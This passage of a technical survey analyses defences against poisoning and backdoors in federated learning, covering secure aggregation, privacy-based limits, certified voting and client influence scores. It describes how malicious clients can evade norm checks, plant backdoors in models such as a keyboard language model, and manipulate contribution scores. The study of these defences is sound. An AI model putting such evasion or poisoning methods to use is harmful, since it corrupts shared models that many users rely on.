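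If the server receives individual updates, it can clip them again on arrival. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, prevents this by hiding the individual updates from the server. Each pair of phones shares a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two phones hold 3 and 4 and share the number 50, they send 53 and $-46$, and the server can recover only the sum, 7. Google used secure aggregation for two of the models in the 2023 report, one for US English and one for Spanish in Spain. Xu and colleagues found that training with secure aggregation was notably slower.

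The protocol itself limits each phone's influence only very loosely. Its arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock, and the published algorithm makes that number large enough to hold the sum of 6,500 honest updates. A dishonest phone can use the entire range. For a model with 2.4 million parameters, the formulas imply that one phone could shift the sum by about 190,000 times the clipping limit. The server would probably detect this, since an average update longer than 5 proves that some phone broke the rules, though not which one. But a careful attacker could keep the average just below 5 and still have several thousand times its permitted influence.

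Google's main protection is to check the software that sends the update. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) describe a token that each phone uses to show it is running a genuine client, to defend against networks of hijacked or simulated devices. This check also indirectly supports the timer, which runs on the phone too. The check doesn't examine the update itself, so an attacker who gets past it faces no further test.

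Proofs of bounded norm would close this gap. Each phone sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its update without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof that the update's length is within the limit. The server can reject a phone whose proof fails, and it can check that the phone used the same update in the secure sum. Two research protocols, RoFL and ACORN, combine such proofs with secure aggregation. The work grows with the size of the model because the proof has to cover every parameter. For Gboard, each phone's proof would have to cover 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, and the server would have to verify 6,500 proofs in every round, on top of running a protocol that already slows training.

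Trusted execution environments could enforce the limit with less overhead, since the software inside one can clip each contribution itself without showing it to Google. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes a related system for collecting statistics, in which outsiders can inspect all the server software that affects privacy. Such a system relies on the processor to isolate that software correctly. Like proofs of bounded norm, it would not stop attacks that stay within the limit, such as DOPA.

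## Guarantees against manipulation by a few clients

Random noise that hides whether a client took part in training also limits how much that client can manipulate the finished model. Clipping alone bounds only the client's effect on a single round. Training many models on separate groups of clients and combining their predictions by vote gives another kind of guarantee, because each client can change only one vote.

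### How privacy limits manipulation

Suppose an attacker wants a keyboard model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Let $p$ be the probability that training produces such a model without the attacker, and $p_1$ the probability when the attacker takes part. If training satisfies user-level differential privacy, then

$$p_1 \le e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta .$$

The inequality holds for the worst possible data, so an attacker can't exceed it by choosing data cleverly. It also holds for a client that sends arbitrary updates, as long as the server clips them and limits how often the client takes part. This is because the privacy proof uses only the length and number of a user's updates. Gboard's phones clip their own updates, so there the inequality holds for a person who types misleading text on genuine software, but not for a hacked phone.

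If a second attacker joins a run that already includes the first, the same inequality applies again:

$$p_2 \le e^{\varepsilon} p_1 + \delta \le e^{2\varepsilon} p + (e^{\varepsilon} + 1)\,\delta .$$

Repeating the step for $k$ attackers gives

$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon} p + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta .$$

With a very small $\delta$, $k$ malicious clients can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of about $e^{k\varepsilon}$ compared with a run without them. Compared with a run in which the same clients behave honestly, the exponent can double, because a replacement counts as two changes.

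### The limit in numbers

Google's first Gboard model with a formal guarantee had $\rho = 0.81$. The standard conversion is

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)},$$

which gives about 9.45 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is then about 12,700, so one user could raise the probability of an outcome from 1 in 100,000 to about 13%. Google's own figure of 8.9 comes from a tighter conversion and lowers the 13% to about 7%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the same outcome could only reach 2.7 in 100,000.

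Most of the 13% is a product of the conversion. Applying Hölder's inequality to the definition of $\rho$ gives a better limit for rare outcomes,

$$p_1 \le \exp\!\Big(-\big(\sqrt{\ln(1/p)} - \sqrt{\rho}\,\big)^2\Big),$$

which holds when $p$ is below $e^{-\rho}$. For an outcome of 1 in 100,000 the result is 0.2%. When $k$ users act together they can change the noisy sums by $k$ times as much, so $k^2\rho$ takes the place of $\rho$. The table shows how far they could raise the probability of that outcome.

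| Users acting together | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\rho = 0.81$, converted to $\varepsilon$ | $\rho = 0.81$, used directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.0074% | no limit | 7.9% |
| 3 | 0.020% | no limit | 62% |
| 10 | 22% | no limit | no limit |

At $\rho = 0.81$, the guarantee is useful against one dishonest user but nearly worthless against three. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it still rules out near-certain success by ten dishonest users. Neither guarantee helps against an attacker who controls thousands of phones.

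The limit also gives little protection when an outcome is already fairly likely. If a model has a 30% chance of making some mistake without an attack, one user at $\varepsilon = 1$ could raise that to 74%, because the 70% chance of avoiding the mistake can shrink by a factor of at most 2.7, to 26%.

### The number of records an attacker must change

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this argument to calculate how much data an attacker has to change. They define a loss for the attacker that is lower the closer the trained model comes to the attacker's goal, such as the squared distance from a model the attacker wants. If the loss is never negative, its expected value before the attack, $J$, is the integral over all levels $a \ge 0$ of the probability that the loss exceeds $a$. When $\delta = 0$, changing $k$ records can shrink each of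 these probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so the expected loss after the attack is at least $e^{-k\varepsilon} J$.

To divide the cost by $\tau$, an attacker must change at least $\ln(\tau)/\varepsilon$ records. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker must change at least 7 records to halve the cost and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth. If $\delta > 0$, the guarantee is weaker, and a finite number of changes may reduce the cost to zero.

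These are minimum numbers, and the attacks Ma and colleagues built had to change more records. On an artificial dataset of 317 points with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attack that tried to produce a particular model reduced the objective it was minimizing to 1.20 by changing every point, but only to 3.43 by changing ten. On a dataset of 1,598 red wines with $\varepsilon = 1$, changing about 6% of the records noticeably raised the predicted quality of a poor wine. The attacks generally fell short of the theoretical limit, either because better attacks exist or because the limit doesn't take into account how the particular model learns. The bound is also stated in terms of records rather than users.

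### Certified predictions

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to users and derived certificates for single predictions. A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change as long as no more than a stated number of clients misbehave.

Let $F_A$ be the confidence in the leading answer, averaged over all the models that private training might produce, and $F_B$ the average confidence in the runner-up. Leaving $\delta$ aside, $k$ attackers can divide $F_A$ by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply $F_B$ by at most the same factor. The leading answer therefore stays in front if

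$$\frac{F_A}{F_B} > e^{2k\varepsilon} .$$

Suppose the average confidence is 95% for the leading answer and 5% for the runner-up, a ratio of 19. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the prediction is certified against two attackers, because the ratio exceeds $e^2 \approx 7.4$, but not against three, because it is below $e^3 \approx 20.1$. With $\varepsilon = 8.9$, certifying the prediction against even one attacker would require a ratio of about 54 million.

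More noise lowers $\varepsilon$ but also makes the model less confident, so an intermediate amount works best. In a test with 200 users and two handwritten digits, zero and one, Xie and colleagues certified predictions against about four malicious users at $\varepsilon = 0.63$, where the model was 97% accurate without an attack. Elsewhere they report about five users at $\varepsilon \approx 0.4$, which conflicts with their statement that 0.63 gave the largest number. The best $\varepsilon$ was lower on harder tasks, at 0.15 for telling aeroplanes from birds and 0.22 for classifying the mood of tweets. When users' data differed more, the model was less confident and the certificates covered fewer attackers.

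The guarantee holds against four of the 200 users, or 2%, on about the easiest image task. The number is this low partly because $\delta$ is large, at 0.0029. With $\delta$ included, the formula can't certify a prediction against more than four users at $\varepsilon = 0.63$, even if every model is completely confident. A smaller $\delta$ would remove this limit but require more noise for the same $\varepsilon$.

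A more basic difficulty is that the certificate covers the average prediction of many models, while an operator normally trains and deploys one. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate the averages for their accuracy certificates. Each training run uses the private data again, so the privacy losses add up. For the aeroplane and bird task, they calculate a total $\varepsilon$ of 10.15 for a certificate against four users at 80% confidence, from 70 models at $\varepsilon = 0.145$ each. An operator that publishes the averaged predictions therefore gets the certificate but loses much of the privacy that a single run provides.

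### Certificates compared with tests

Defenses usually appear more resistant in experiments than anyone can prove. According to Xie and colleagues, Naseri and colleagues (2022) found that user-level and record-level privacy can both defend against backdoors in practice. Naseri and colleagues did not prove how many attackers either one can withstand.

Xie and colleagues' own tests show the same gap between the proven limit on attackers' success and what attacks achieved. The strongest attacks came close to the limit when there were few attackers, but fell well short of it when there were more. Private training kept high accuracy on the aeroplane and bird task against known attacks by up to ten clients, and did about as well as Krum, MultiKrum, the median and the trimmed mean, or better. Attackers who multiplied their updates by 50 or 100 gained almost nothing, because the server clipped the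 updates.

Tests of a defense cover only the attacks that researchers tried. DOPA, a later attack, works differently from attacks that scale up their updates, and it succeeds with updates well inside a clipping limit. A certificate also covers attacks not yet invented, but only if the attacker controls no more than the stated number of clients.

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used noise to certify predictions without relying on differential privacy. In each round, the server averages the clients' updates, clips the whole model's parameters to a fixed maximum length and adds noise. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote among their predictions. A backdoor inserted in one round changes the model, but clipping keeps the model within a fixed distance of where it would have been. The noise in later rounds then makes the models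 with and without the backdoor harder to tell apart. If the original change was small enough, the vote stays the same.

CRFL's certificate assumes that all the attackers strike in the same round and that their changes to the training data stay below a certain size. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *FLCert* that a real client can change its data as much as it likes, so they count CRFL's certified accuracy as zero once a single client is malicious. The zero reflects the lack of a proof against unrestricted clients, not a successful attack on every image. CRFL's noise can also greatly reduce accuracy on the main task. In tests reported in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), enough noise to stop a known backdoor attack, F3BA, in most rounds reduced CRFL's main-task accuracy to little more than half that of plain averaging.

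### Voting over separate groups

FLCert, the method of Cao and colleagues, does not need to limit what a malicious client does. The server assigns each client to one of $N$ groups by hashing its user ID. Each group trains its own model, using whatever aggregation rule the operator prefers. To classify an input, the server runs all $N$ models on it and returns the label with the most votes.

A malicious client may take over its group's model, but it has no contact with the other groups. The server also fixes the random choices made during training, so the other groups produce exactly the models they would have produced without the attack, and the client can change only one vote.

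Suppose 21 models vote 14 to 7. Each malicious client can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Three clients can bring the result to 11 to 10, so the winner stays the same. Four could turn it into 10 to 11. In general, if the winner has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up $n_B$, the number of malicious clients that cannot change the result is

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

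with one vote taken off the lead first if a tie would go to the runner-up. Without further assumptions about how the groups train, no larger number is possible.

If the observed vote is 14 to 7 and at most three clients are malicious, undoing their influence could not change the winner, so the operator doesn't need to know whether an attack has already happened. The operator does need to stop people from registering many accounts, because a person with four accounts in four different groups controls four votes and could reverse this result.

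*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) describes an earlier version of the method, which draws each group at random from all clients, so the groups can overlap. With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and ten in each group, about 18% of all possible groups contain at least one malicious client. If all the models trained on those groups switched their votes from the winner to the runner-up, the winner's lead would shrink by about 37 percentage points, so a prediction needs a larger lead to be certified. On MNIST, 88% of predictions were both correct and certified against 20 malicious clients. The server trained models for only 500 of the possible groups, so these certificates have a small chance of being wrong, while those for disjoint groups are certain.

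### The accuracy cost of voting

With disjoint groups, FLCert certified 81% of MNIST predictions as correct when 100 of 1,000 clients were malicious. It used 500 groups averaging two clients each, so a typical model learned ten digits from about 120 images. A prediction needed a lead of at least 200 votes to be safe from 100 malicious clients. Certified accuracy fell to 74% when clients held different mixtures of digits. These certificates still cover 10% of clients on a ten-digit task, far more than the privacy certificates covered on a two-digit task.

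Without an attack, one model trained on everyone's data was more accurate than the vote on all five datasets that Cao and colleagues tested. The vote is less accurate because each model is trained on a small part of the data, and the loss grows with the number of groups. On MNIST with evenly spread data, the loss was at most 19 percentage points, since the vote's accuracy without an attack cannot be lower than its certified accuracy of 81%. Using fewer groups would make each model more accurate, but the winning label would have a smaller lead in votes to protect it from an attack. With 21 groups, a federation of 1,000 clients could never certify a prediction against more than ten clients, even when all the models agreed.

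Training a model for each group doesn't have to take more work from each client than training a single model. A group's model needed about 100 rounds with every member taking part, while a single model for all clients needed about 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each. With the same amount of work per client, certified accuracy was 73% when clients held different mixtures of digits, one point below the maximum. However, the operator must store 500 models and run all of them for every prediction.

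The method works poorly for small federations. If five hospitals were split into five groups, each would train alone and benefit from the others' data only through the vote. A prediction on which all five models agreed would be safe from two malicious hospitals. With two groups, a prediction would be safe from even one malicious hospital only if both models agreed and the tie-breaking rule favoured their answer.

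The limit on attackers also applies to honest clients with unusual knowledge. Suppose hospitals are divided into 21 groups that each train a model, and only one hospital treats a rare disease. Its data can train its own group's model to recognize the disease, but the other 20 models will outvote that one. Under plain averaging, the hospital's data could at least shift the model that everyone uses.

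### Combining privacy with robust aggregation

An operator may want to protect honest users' privacy and withstand Byzantine clients at the same time. Doing both by adding noise to the output of a robust aggregation rule can take a lot of noise, because the noise must hide the large jump in the output that one changed record can cause, as the SMEA example showed.

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, worked out the smallest error that any algorithm can guarantee when the server is trustworthy. Let $n$ be the number of clients, $f$ the number of Byzantine ones, $d$ the number of parameters and $G^2$ the limit on the spread of honest gradients. In the worst case, the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is at least of the order of

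$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 + \Big(1 + \frac{f}{n}\Big)\,\frac{d\,G^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (n-f)^2} .$$

The first term is the same unavoidable error that Byzantine clients cause without privacy. The second is the error that privacy adds. Byzantine clients increase it by leaving fewer honest clients to share the noise and by introducing the factor $1 + f/n$, which is always below 1.5.

Adding clients reduces only the privacy term. For a model with 10,000 parameters, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and 1% Byzantine clients, the Byzantine term is $0.01\,G^2$ and the privacy term is $0.57\,G^2$ with 1,000 clients. With 10,000 clients, the Byzantine term stays the same and the privacy term falls to $0.0057\,G^2$. The formula leaves out constant factors, so the number of clients at which the two terms are equal is uncertain, but the privacy term is clearly much larger in a small federation.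 More data per client doesn't improve the worst case, because a client's records might all be copies of one another.

Xiang and colleagues also propose ByzULDP, an algorithm whose error matches this bound up to constant factors for strongly convex problems, which have a single best model. Clients clip their gradients and send running averages. Before applying the robust rule, the server mixes each client's message with the previous round's noisy result. If the previous result makes up 90% of the mixture, a client's new information makes up only 10%, so hiding it takes less noise. Reusing the previous result reveals nothing more because the noise already protects it. For problems that are not strongly convex, such as training neural networks, the team proves how quickly training converges but not that the remaining error is the smallest possible.

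The privacy definition in this work covers only changes to honest clients' data, so it doesn't limit a Byzantine client's effect on any outcome to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The robust rule protects against Byzantine clients by limiting the training error, but it doesn't certify individual predictions.

If clients don't trust the server, they can add noise to their updates before sending them, which is called local differential privacy. Earlier work showed that this noise makes it harder for a robust rule to recognise attackers and increases the training error. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found that more privacy noise first increases and then reduces the generalisation error, the difference between a model's loss on its training data and on new data.

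The explanation builds on the team's earlier result that attackers can make the model depend heavily on one honest record by changing their behaviour when they detect it. A little noise doesn't stop them from detecting the record, but it spreads out the honest updates and gives false ones more room. In the upper bound on the model's sensitivity to one record, the part due to attackers is proportional to

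$$1 + \frac{\sigma}{C}\sqrt{1 + \frac{d}{n-f}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $C$ the limit on gradient length. With 10 honest clients and 30 parameters, noise with $\sigma = C$ triples this part. Beyond a certain amount of noise, attackers can no longer tell whether the record is present, so they cannot react to it, and the generalisation error starts to fall.

A model can have a low generalisation error and still perform badly. A model that consisted entirely of noise would do equally badly on training data and new data, so its generalisation error would be zero. Performance on new data depends on both generalisation error and training error, and training error keeps rising as clients add noise. The result concerns privacy for single records, so it doesn't show how much noise would protect all of a client's data or limit the influence of a client that sends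 false updates.

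## Estimating each client's actual influence

An operator that relies on noise or voting knows how much damage a few clients could do, but not which clients helped or harmed the model in a particular run. It may need that information to pay clients for useful data, trace a fault or decide whom to exclude. Retraining without each client in turn would give exact answers, but with 100 clients and 2,000 rounds it would take another 200,000 rounds, and the remaining clients would have to be available for all of them. In *CERBERUS*, Naseri, Shen and colleagues (2022) used security logs from 5,419 organisations to train a model that predicts security incidents. They considered retraining without each organisation impractical, so they did it for only 20.

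### An estimate carried from round to round

Xue and colleagues estimate influence during the original training run, with a method they call Fed-Influence. A client can affect the result of a round in two ways. If it takes part, its update enters the average. Its earlier updates also changed the model from which all the other clients started the round. The estimate $\epsilon_t$ of client $c$'s influence after round $t$ adds these two effects together, starting from $\epsilon_0 = 0$:

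$$\epsilon_t = M_t\,\epsilon_{t-1} + \big(w_t^{-c} - w_t\big).$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model and $w_t^{-c}$ is the average of the same round's local models with client $c$'s left out. The server can calculate this difference directly, and it is zero when the client doesn't take part. The matrix $M_t$ estimates how much of the earlier difference remains after the other clients have trained:

$$M_t = \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \prod_{i=1}^{m} \big(I - \eta H_{k,i}\big),$$

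where $p_k$ is the weight of client $k$ once $c$ is gone, $m$ the number of local training steps and $\eta$ the step size. $H_{k,i}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the client's loss curves.

The five clients pull a one-parameter model toward 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 3. Each takes one step of size 0.1 per round, and the server averages the results with equal weights. Starting from 0, the first round gives 0.142 with all five clients and 0.1025 without the fifth, so the fifth client's influence is $-0.0395$. The second derivative is 1, so $M_t = 0.9$ and nine tenths of this difference carries over to the second round. Leaving out the client's second update adds another $-0.0395$, for a total of $-0.07505$. Retraining without the client gives the same figure. After many rounds the estimate settles at $-0.395$, which is the final model without the client (1.025)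 minus the final model with it (1.42).

The estimate is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. In most models the curvature changes with the parameters, so each round adds some error to the estimate.

### When the error grows

Let $e$ be the largest error that one round can add, and $\gamma$ the largest factor by which a round's local training can stretch an existing difference. The total error after $t$ rounds is then at most

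$$e\,\big(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{t-1}\big).$$

The table shows what this means after 200 rounds for three values of $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Typical cause | Growth of the limit | Limit after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The loss curves upward in every direction and steps are small | Bounded | $10\,e$ |
| 1 | The loss is convex but flat in some directions | Linear | $200\,e$ |
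| 1.1 | The loss curves downward in some direction, or steps are too large | Exponential | About 1.9 billion $\times\, e$ |

Neural networks usually belong in the last row because their loss has negative curvature in some directions, and two slightly different models move further apart along those directions as they train. The same instability is why a small early change can lead training to a different solution.

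Dropping the carried-over term $M_t\,\epsilon_{t-1}$ would avoid the exponential growth, but if only five of 100 clients took part in a round, the other 95 would have an estimated influence of zero. Xue and colleagues compromise with layer-wise truncation. The server estimates influence separately for each layer and checks whether $M_t$ makes the carried-over part longer. Once it does, the server drops that part for that layer in all later rounds. In a test on a simplified network, the error without truncation rose sharply at about round 120. By round 200, the estimate for the only layer that needed truncation had a length on the order of $10^{11}$.

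The theoretical guarantee for truncation is weak, so the case for using it depends on experiments. If no client's true influence is longer than $C$, the error is at most about $\gamma C$. In the layers that need truncation, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, which makes this bound looser than the bound of $C$ for estimating zero for every client.

The Hessian is also too large to compute for most networks, since a model with a million parameters has a trillion second derivatives. Instead, each client sends the server gradients from 50 randomly chosen examples at every local step, and the server approximates the curvature from products of these gradients. These products can't represent downward curvature, so the server's check can detect a difference that grows because steps are too large but misses growth caused by the loss curving downward.

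With two local steps per round, a client sends 100 extra lists of numbers, each as long as the model. Xue and colleagues call the added communication slight, but that is true only compared with sending a Hessian. They also say the method reveals no private data. However, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* that even ordinary updates can leak training data, and a gradient from one example is not combined with others that could obscure it.

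### Estimates compared with retraining

To test the method, Xue and colleagues retrained models without individual clients and compared the true change in test loss with the estimated change. They used synthetic data and FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer.

| Data and model | Clients | Rounds | Correlation with true influence on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, logistic regression | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9857 |
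| FEMNIST, simplified network, similar data at each client | 50 | 500 | 0.7957 |
| FEMNIST, neural network, different data at each client | 100 | 2,000 | 0.6200 |

A correlation of 0.62 means the estimates account for about 38% of the variation in true influence. That may be enough to find some of the most helpful and harmful clients, but it is a poor basis for deciding which of two similar clients deserves more credit. The last test is the closest to a real deployment, where clients' data differ and the model is a neural network.

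The team then removed the clients whose estimated influence was most harmful and continued training. On the synthetic data, removing 30% of clients at round 700 raised final accuracy from 53.86% to 55.66%. On FEMNIST, removing 5% at round 1,500 raised it from 76.10% to 76.50%. Removing the most valuable clients made the models much worse, and removing clients at random had an effect in between, so the estimates were informative. But the gains are small, and they are less convincing because the team tried removing several different fractions of clients.

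### Shapley values

Even when the operator has the resources to retrain, leave-one-out can give valuable data a score of zero if another client holds the same records. Suppose hospitals A and B hold identical records, while C has different ones. Training on data from A, B or both raises accuracy by 12 points over the starting model. C's data alone adds 10 points, and C's data combined with data from A, B or both adds 28. Removing only A or only B leaves the gain at 28 points because the other has the same records, so both hospitals score zero, even though removing both would reduce the gain to 10.

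The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages what a client adds to every possible coalition of other clients. If $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained by coalition $S$, and there are $n$ clients, the value of client $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} .$$

This is the same as letting the clients join one at a time and averaging over every possible order.

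| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 0 | 16 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 0 | 16 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| C, A, B | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| **Average** | **7** | **7** | **14** |

The values add up to the full 28 points, and the two hospitals with identical data get equal scores. Scoring clients by what they add on their own would give A and B 12 points each, counting their shared records twice. Richardson, Rokvic and colleagues make a similar point about single records in *Privately computing influence in regression models*. If some records in a batch are redundant, their separate scores overstate what they contribute together.

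Exact Shapley values take even more computation than leave-one-out. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) explains that they require evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions, which is more than a million for 20 clients. A common shortcut trains only one model. In each round, the server averages each coalition's updates and tests the result, then combines the scores across rounds. With nine clients, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found that this shortcut ranked clients almost exactly as full retraining did, with rank correlations of 0.966 to 0.996 on four image datasets. Leave-one-out scores from a single round had correlations of only 0.48 to 0.75.

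Faster approximations can lose most of the information. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2025), Pejo, Biczok and colleagues tested one that samples the orders in which clients join and skips small gains. The five clients had similar images, but some of their labels were random. The table compares each client's share of the total score under plain averaging with a score based on how closely its updates align with the shared result.

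| Share of random labels | Approximate Shapley score | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.203 | 0.215 |
| 25% | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| 50% | 0.197 | 0.206 |
| 75% | 0.218 | 0.193 |
| 100% | 0.189 | 0.173 |

The client with 75% random labels got the highest Shapley score. The similarity score ranked the clients correctly at first, but not when the server used Krum. With Krum, the client with entirely random labels scored 0.212 and the one with clean labels scored 0.188. A score therefore depends on the aggregation rule as well as the client's data.

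Secure aggregation also hides individual updates from the server, so it can't test different combinations of them. Each client can subtract its own update from the total and report the effect, but then it determines its own score. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose Everybody-Else, which scores each client using only the other clients' reports. Each client reports how much the shared model improves on a model with only its own update, and how well a model built from the others' updates performs. The server then rescales the scores so that they add up to the shared model's performance.

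In Jaramillo Velez and colleagues' three-client example, A contributes nothing, B contributes 1 and C contributes 2. Everybody-Else scores them 0.75, 1 and 1.25, which ranks them correctly but gives A a quarter of the total reward. The researchers accept this because ignoring a client's own reports when scoring it makes the scores harder to manipulate. The rescaling weakens that protection. If A falsely reports zeros, B's and C's scores fall to 0.5 and 1, and A's rises to 1.5, the highest of the three. The researchers recognise that a client can lower others' scores this way, and suggest screening for anomalous reports or replacing the sum with a median.

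### Private votes on an update

Other clients can also judge an update before it enters the model. In *A Practical Influence Approximation for Privacy-Preserving Data Filtering in Federated Learning* (Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings, 2022), they only have to decide whether it helps or harms. The method, called lazy influence, works as follows:

1. A client trains the current model briefly on its own data, changing only the last layer. It clips this change, adds noise for privacy and sends the layer to all other clients.
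2. Each of them compares the loss of the old and new models on its own private test data, and votes $+1$ if the new model is better or $-1$ if it is worse.
3. To hide its test data, the voter sometimes replaces its vote with a coin flip.
4. The server adds up the votes on each client and divides the totals into a high and a low cluster. It rejects clients whose totals fall below the midpoint between the two cluster centres.

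At $\varepsilon = 1$, a voter flips the coin about 76% of the time, so it reports its true vote only about 62% of the time. If all 99 voters rate an update as helpful, about 62 will report that on average. That is still a clear majority, but with only ten voters, chance could easily reverse the result.

Rokvic and colleagues tested the filter on one round with 100 clients, 30 of which had random labels on 90% of their images. When clients held similar data from CIFAR-10, the filter caught 97% of the bad clients, and 92% of those it rejected were bad. When clients held very different mixtures of classes, it still caught 94%, but only 69% of the rejected clients were bad, which implies that it rejected about 13 of the 70 honest clients. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, only 55% of the rejected clients were bad, which implies that it rejected about 22 of the 70 honest clients.

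With 500 clients, the share of rejected clients that were actually bad rose to 85% on the uneven CIFAR-10 data, because more voters had data resembling that of any given client. A federation of a few hospitals can't improve the filter this way. Dividing unequal totals into two clusters to set the threshold also always leaves somebody in the lower one, so the filter, as described, would reject some clients even if everyone were honest. The method also assumes that clients follow the protocol, so it has no defence against those who vote dishonestly.

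### Influence without a server

In peer-to-peer training each participant ends up with its own model, so there is no single result to compare. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, measure how one participant's batch of training data changes test loss across the network. A participant trains on the batch, then its neighbours average the resulting model with their own. For participant $j$ and its direct neighbours, the estimate is

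$$-\,q_j\,\nabla L(\theta_j)^\top \Delta_j \;-\; \sum_{k} q_k W_{kj}\,\nabla L(\theta_k)^\top \Delta_j .$$

$\Delta_j$ is the change that the batch made to $j$'s parameters, $W_{kj}$ is the weight that neighbour $k$ gives to $j$'s model, and $q_k$ is the importance of $k$'s results to the group. The gradients $\nabla L$ measure how each participant's test loss responds to a change in its parameters. A negative total means the batch reduced the loss.

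For participants further away, the formula multiplies the weights along each path and includes the same curvature factors as Fed-Influence. Suppose participants form a ring and each averages its own model equally with those of its two neighbours. If one participant's model changes, a direct neighbour receives a third of the change and a participant two steps away receives a ninth. Zhu and colleagues describe this as exponential decay, but the weights across the whole ring still add up to one, so the influence spreads over more participants and disappears only if their training removes it.

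A participant's influence depends on its position in the network as well as its data. The same batch had much more influence when it came from a participant whose model others weighted heavily, which fits the earlier finding that well-connected attackers need few accomplices. In tests with 32 participants, the estimates for direct neighbours closely followed measured changes in loss. This was an easier test than the one for Fed-Influence, because it measured the effect of one batch over one exchange of models, while Xue and colleagues repeated the whole training run without the client.

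A participant can also score each neighbour separately and use the scores to choose partners. When one of five neighbours had random labels, its score usually stood out. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) also studies peer-to-peer training, but uses the Shapley value as its standard for a fair score.

### From scores to limits

An operator can act on a score by reweighting the client, excluding it or auditing its data. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) turns each round's leave-one-out scores into weights and gives harmful clients a very small weight rather than none. *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation* (2025) compares each update with a gradient from validation data and builds a score over many rounds. Reweighting can work well against bad data. In a test with nine clients whose share of random labels ranged from 0% to 100%, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues got better models by weighting clients by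 score than by weighting them equally.

But reweighting gives trusted clients more influence. If the three hospitals have equal weight and a clipping limit of $M$, replacing one update can move the average by at most $2M/3$. Weighting them by their Shapley values would give C half the total weight, so replacing its update could move the average by up to $M$. C could earn that weight with good data and then send a harmful update.

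Exclusion also comes too late to undo past influence. When Xue and colleagues removed clients at round 1,500, the model kept what those clients had already contributed. Voting before aggregation avoids this delay, but a client that passes the vote can still send a harmful update later.

The clients that Xue and colleagues removed weren't attackers. FEMNIST contains real people's handwriting, and a writer with unusual letters can appear harmful because few examples in the test set resemble theirs. A hospital that treats a rare disease can appear harmful for the same reason. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) warns that validation data may be missing or biased, and that similarity scores may penalise updates that are informative but different. Excluding low-scoring clients could therefore raise average accuracy while making the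 model worse for unusual cases.

An average score can also make the opposite error and miss a backdoor. In tests by Naseri and colleagues, attackers who controlled 1% of the organisations planted a backdoor that worked 94% of the time, while precision on the main task fell only from 0.69 to 0.65. Divided equally among about 54 attackers, that drop is less than 0.001 each. Limiting the length of updates was quite effective against the same attack. Fed-Influence has an advantage in tracing a backdoor because it estimates the change in the model's parameters, so an operator who later discovers the trigger can estimate each client's effect on it without retraining. Until then, the operator doesn't know which behaviour to test.

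Scores also become less reliable once clients have a reason to manipulate them. One way is to erase everyone else's work, as in the attack by Alipour and Amiri. Pejo and colleagues designed subtler attacks for a client that can see the others' updates and the server's validation data. One attack raised the attacker's approximate Shapley score in the third round by 103% on average when five clients had similar data. This needn't harm the model, since the attacker gets a high score by fitting the validation data well. Another lowers a chosen competitor's score while limiting damage to the model, and it worked with only 1–3% of the validation data. If the operator excludes low scorers, a dishonest company could use this attack to remove an honest rival.

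An audit is less vulnerable to these errors because someone checks the data before the client loses any influence. Naseri and colleagues used an easily computed influence score to choose the 20 organisations for retraining, and removing any of them clearly reduced precision. A similar shortlist could help an auditor find possible faults, though it would miss an attacker with a low score.

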